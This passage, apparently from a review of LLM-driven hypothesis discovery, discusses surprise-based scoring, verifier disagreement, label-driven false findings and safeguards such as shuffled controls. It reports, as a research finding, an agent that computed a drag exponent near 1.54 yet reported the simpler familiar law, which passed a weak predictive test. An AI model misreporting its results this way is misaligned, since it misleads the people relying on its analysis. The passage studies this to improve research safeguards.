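A proposer might also use the data to find something that other models don't already expect. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*. The researchers pre-registered their work, which means that they wrote down their tests and criteria before running them. They used two public benchmarks that list the performance of many neural-network designs. NAS-Bench-201 varies the parts of a network, and HPOBench varies settings such as those used in training. A typical hypothesis is that changing one part helps more when another part is missing. They could check any such claim exactly against the benchmark tables, and only 11% to 14% of all possible claims were true.

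To measure what language models already believed, they had a panel of Claude models rate every possible claim without seeing the tables. Each model divided 100 points among three outcomes: the change helps more under the condition, it helps less, or there is no consistent difference. The researchers averaged the ratings, leaving out the model that was writing the hypotheses. They then converted the averages into probabilities π that matched how often claims with similar ratings were true. The score for a set of claims is

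R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. For example, a true claim that the panel considered 90% likely adds 0.1, a true claim it considered 30% likely adds 0.7, and a false claim it considered 60% likely subtracts 0.6. The total for these three is 0.2. A positive score means that the claims were true more often than the panel expected.

Each proposer wrote ten claims, either directly or after choosing 100 small experiments and reading the results. The table shows how the results changed R and precision (here, the share of claims that were true).

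| Proposer | NAS-Bench-201: change in R | NAS-Bench-201: precision | HPOBench: change in R | HPOBench: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +1.60 | 69% → 50% | +0.94 | 90% → 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.19 | 87% → 75% | +0.42 | 90% → 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.57 | 79% → 45% | +0.11 | 81% → 82% |

Only GPT's gains were statistically significant. To check whether these gains came from the measurements, Yang and Shi gave GPT the same experiments with the results shuffled or withheld. On both benchmarks, GPT scored higher with the real results than with either control, so it was using the data. But on HPOBench, asking GPT for 40 claims without any measurements worked about as well and cost less. On NAS-Bench-201, GPT found more unexpected truths but also made many more false claims.

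Sonnet relied too heavily on the data. On NAS-Bench-201, each experiment changed one part of one network, and the result often depended on peculiarities of that network. Sonnet followed such results even when they contradicted its own earlier ratings. Claims that contradicted those ratings made up 37% of its total, compared with 5% of Opus's, and only 24% of them were true. When the prompt asked Sonnet to propose only claims that its own knowledge also supported, its precision rose from 44% to 60%, which was still lower than with no measurements.

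For Opus, the answer depended on which models were on the panel. With GPT added, the measurements raised Opus's score on NAS-Bench-201 by a significant 0.90. GPT already predicted most of the true claims that Opus made without measurements, and the measurements led Opus to make less predictable ones. A score of this kind therefore measures how surprising a claim is to particular models, which doesn't show that it would surprise an expert.

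The largest confirmed improvement for Sonnet required no measurements. Sonnet wrote 30 claims, then chose ten in a separate step, with instructions to prefer claims it believed but expected other models to doubt. This raised R by 1.77 and precision from 79% to 83%. The gain depended heavily on a few claims that appeared in many runs. Yang and Shi tested the method fully with only one model on one benchmark, and they found no clear sign that Sonnet chose claims by comparing its beliefs with those of other models.

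The study's original score was flawed because it ignored the possibility that a change makes no difference. The panel gave only the probability that a change helps more, and the researchers subtracted this from 100 to get the probability that it helps less. If the panel's real beliefs were 30% for more, 10% for less and 60% for no difference, "helps less" would get 70% instead of 10%. As a result, no true "helps less" claim counted as surprising, although such claims made up more than half of the true ones. Measurements led Opus to propose more "helps more" claims, so its score rose, and the pre-registered tests confirmed the gain. Pre-registration kept the researchers from changing the tests to suit the results, but it didn't ensure that the score was valid, and the gain disappeared once they corrected it.

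### When verifiers read the same sentence differently

The verifier also contributes its own assumptions, so a description's score depends partly on which person or model checks it.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared their own judgments with those of 13 language models on 14 political science tasks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average α between people was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an α with people between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the α between people fell to 0.28, and the same models' α with people fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

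The concept mattered more than whether the verifier was a person or a recent model. People agreed closely about negative campaigning (0.87), but no better than chance about emotive rhetoric (−0.02). A description such as "uses emotive rhetoric" could therefore get a high score from one verifier and a low score from another, even if neither made an obvious mistake. Models also disagreed most about the texts people disagreed about, and small changes in the prompt affected most models more on those texts.

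For one task, Nakamura and colleagues added definitions and rules for difficult cases to the instructions, which raised agreement between people from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more closely with people, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions. A short description may therefore need a longer definition before anyone can test it reliably.

Higher agreement is possible for some psychological concepts. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people judged whether texts showed ambition or envy. Their agreement was 0.75 on a similar scale, and a language model's answers were 92% accurate. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed with a model's labels of research agents' reasoning 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. The experts checked only 25 of the 626 records, including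 some from before the researchers improved the prompt.

High agreement doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. Suppose two collections have 2,000 texts each, and 20% of the texts in each are sarcastic. A verifier labels one collection perfectly but mistakes slang for sarcasm in 5% of the texts in the other. It labels 97.5% of all the texts correctly, yet it finds sarcasm in 20% of one collection and 25% of the other, a difference that easily passes a standard significance test.

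Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of error changes a conclusion. They used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models led to a different conclusion from human labels for about 31% of the hypotheses. Missed effects were more common than false ones. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, the researchers could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect.

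Ambiguity could explain some of these errors, since Baumann and colleagues treated human labels as correct, but probably not all of them, because the risk was no lower on tasks where people agreed more closely. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false findings was around 10%. Such a small sample will miss many real effects, but it is useful for checking a surprising one.

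The accuracy of predictions from a whole set of hypotheses also depends on which model applies them. In HypoBench, when models used Qwen's hypotheses on texts from new sources, Qwen itself was 78% accurate, a version of DeepSeek 74%, Llama 68% and GPT-4o mini 65%. Some of Qwen's apparent success may therefore have depended on how particular models interpreted the hypotheses or on what they had already learned.

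Methods such as SASC face a similar problem when a language model writes text to fit a description. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) found that Mistral 7B Instruct's texts became more harassing when it was asked to make them witty. If such a model wrote test sentences for the description "witty", a module that responds to insults might appear to respond to wit. The study used small models, and people can check the sentences, but a score alone would not reveal the mistake.

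### Safeguards

No single test can separate what the data contributed from what the language models brought with them, so researchers need several.

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the proposer without data | Credit to the data for a rule that the proposer could have guessed | Whether the data helped to confirm the guess |
| Reverse the evidence or plant an unexpected rule | A proposer that writes the familiar rule whatever the data shows | Problems that appear only with real patterns |
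| Use a separate verifier that sees only the description and one text | Predictions based on the proposer's knowledge of the task | Mistakes that both models make |
| Correct for the number of hypotheses tested | Rules that pass by luck | Errors in the labels or the choice of test |
| Remove duplicate texts across the data splits | High scores on texts that the proposer has already read | Texts that share an author, event or source |

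The run without data should use the same model and, as far as possible, the same procedure. Otherwise, it may score lower because it had fewer attempts or no ranking. Shuffling the results, as Yang and Shi did, is often a better comparison than withholding them because it keeps the prompt almost identical. Withholding them is still useful, because false results may make a proposer do worse than it would with none.

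A separate verifier is most useful when it isn't told what the researchers are trying to predict. For a hotel review, it should decide whether the review "mentions a birthday or wedding", not whether the review is genuine. In one check in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, GPT-4o judged only whether a text fitted a pattern. Hypotheses written with and without examples still did about equally well, so their similar scores were not due only to GPT-4o's knowledge of the tasks.

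Corrections for multiple tests, such as the one in ExperiGen, depend on a complete count of tests, including rejected hypotheses and alternative prompts. Researchers also need to merge hypotheses that mean the same thing before counting discoveries. In HPOBench, "raising this setting helps more" and "lowering this setting helps less" can state the same claim. For many such pairs, Yang and Shi's original score counted one wording as surprising and the other as not surprising.

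Duplicates are a particular risk in data from the internet, where people often repost the same text. If one joke appears in both the training and test data, a description that fits only that joke may seem to work on new examples. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* removed duplicates from its Reddit data to improve data quality. Exact copies are easy to remove, but lightly edited copies need to be removed too.

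### When prior knowledge helps

Prior knowledge can help when there are only a few examples, because many false rules will fit them by chance. Suppose a proposer considers 10,000 yes-or-no patterns unrelated to the labels and has ten labeled texts. If each pattern is equally likely to be true or false of any text, about ten will match all the labels by luck. Someone who knows the subject can reject most of these immediately and test the rest on new data.

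Bayes' rule describes how prior knowledge and evidence should combine:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one rule than under the other. Suppose that a familiar rule starts out 100 times as likely as an unfamiliar one, and each new example is twice as probable under the unfamiliar rule. The unfamiliar rule becomes the more likely one after the seventh example. A strong prior therefore delays the right answer when the familiar rule is wrong, but enough evidence will overcome it. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), modern reasoning models can calculate exact updates like this when the problem specifies them, although models that answer without reasoning break Bayes' rule. The failures in Zhang and Li's study suggest that agents do not always use this ability when they analyze data.

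A model that proposes hypotheses does not have to weigh the evidence well if a separate test does. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, altered a collection of 800 wildlife observations to reverse five well-known patterns, for example by moving most sightings of fungi from autumn to spring. Their system, DiscoPER, kept proposing hypotheses that seemed to come from its existing knowledge. But it accepted a hypothesis only if the effect was large enough and statistically significant in both the training data and held-out data, and it could test each hypothesis on the held-out data only once. Most proposals failed, and the ones that passed followed the altered data.

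This supports using prior knowledge to suggest rules, provided the test can distinguish the familiar rule from the true one. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, describes a test that could not. An agent analyzed simulated motion in which drag increased with speed to the power of 1.6. It calculated a power of about 1.54 but reported the familiar law in which drag is proportional to speed, because that law was simpler. The wrong law passed the predictive test, with errors of 0.02 and 0.08 against a limit of 0.10. All five runs with this kind of drag passed, but only one recovered the true law. A wider range of speeds would have made the two laws easier to distinguish. The study was incomplete and had too few runs with familiar laws to show that prior knowledge caused the mistakes.

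Testing also cannot find a rule that the language model never proposes. If a spam filter relies on hyperlinks but the language model never suggests them, testing can only reject its other suggestions. This is a reason to combine the language model's suggestions with a numerical search.
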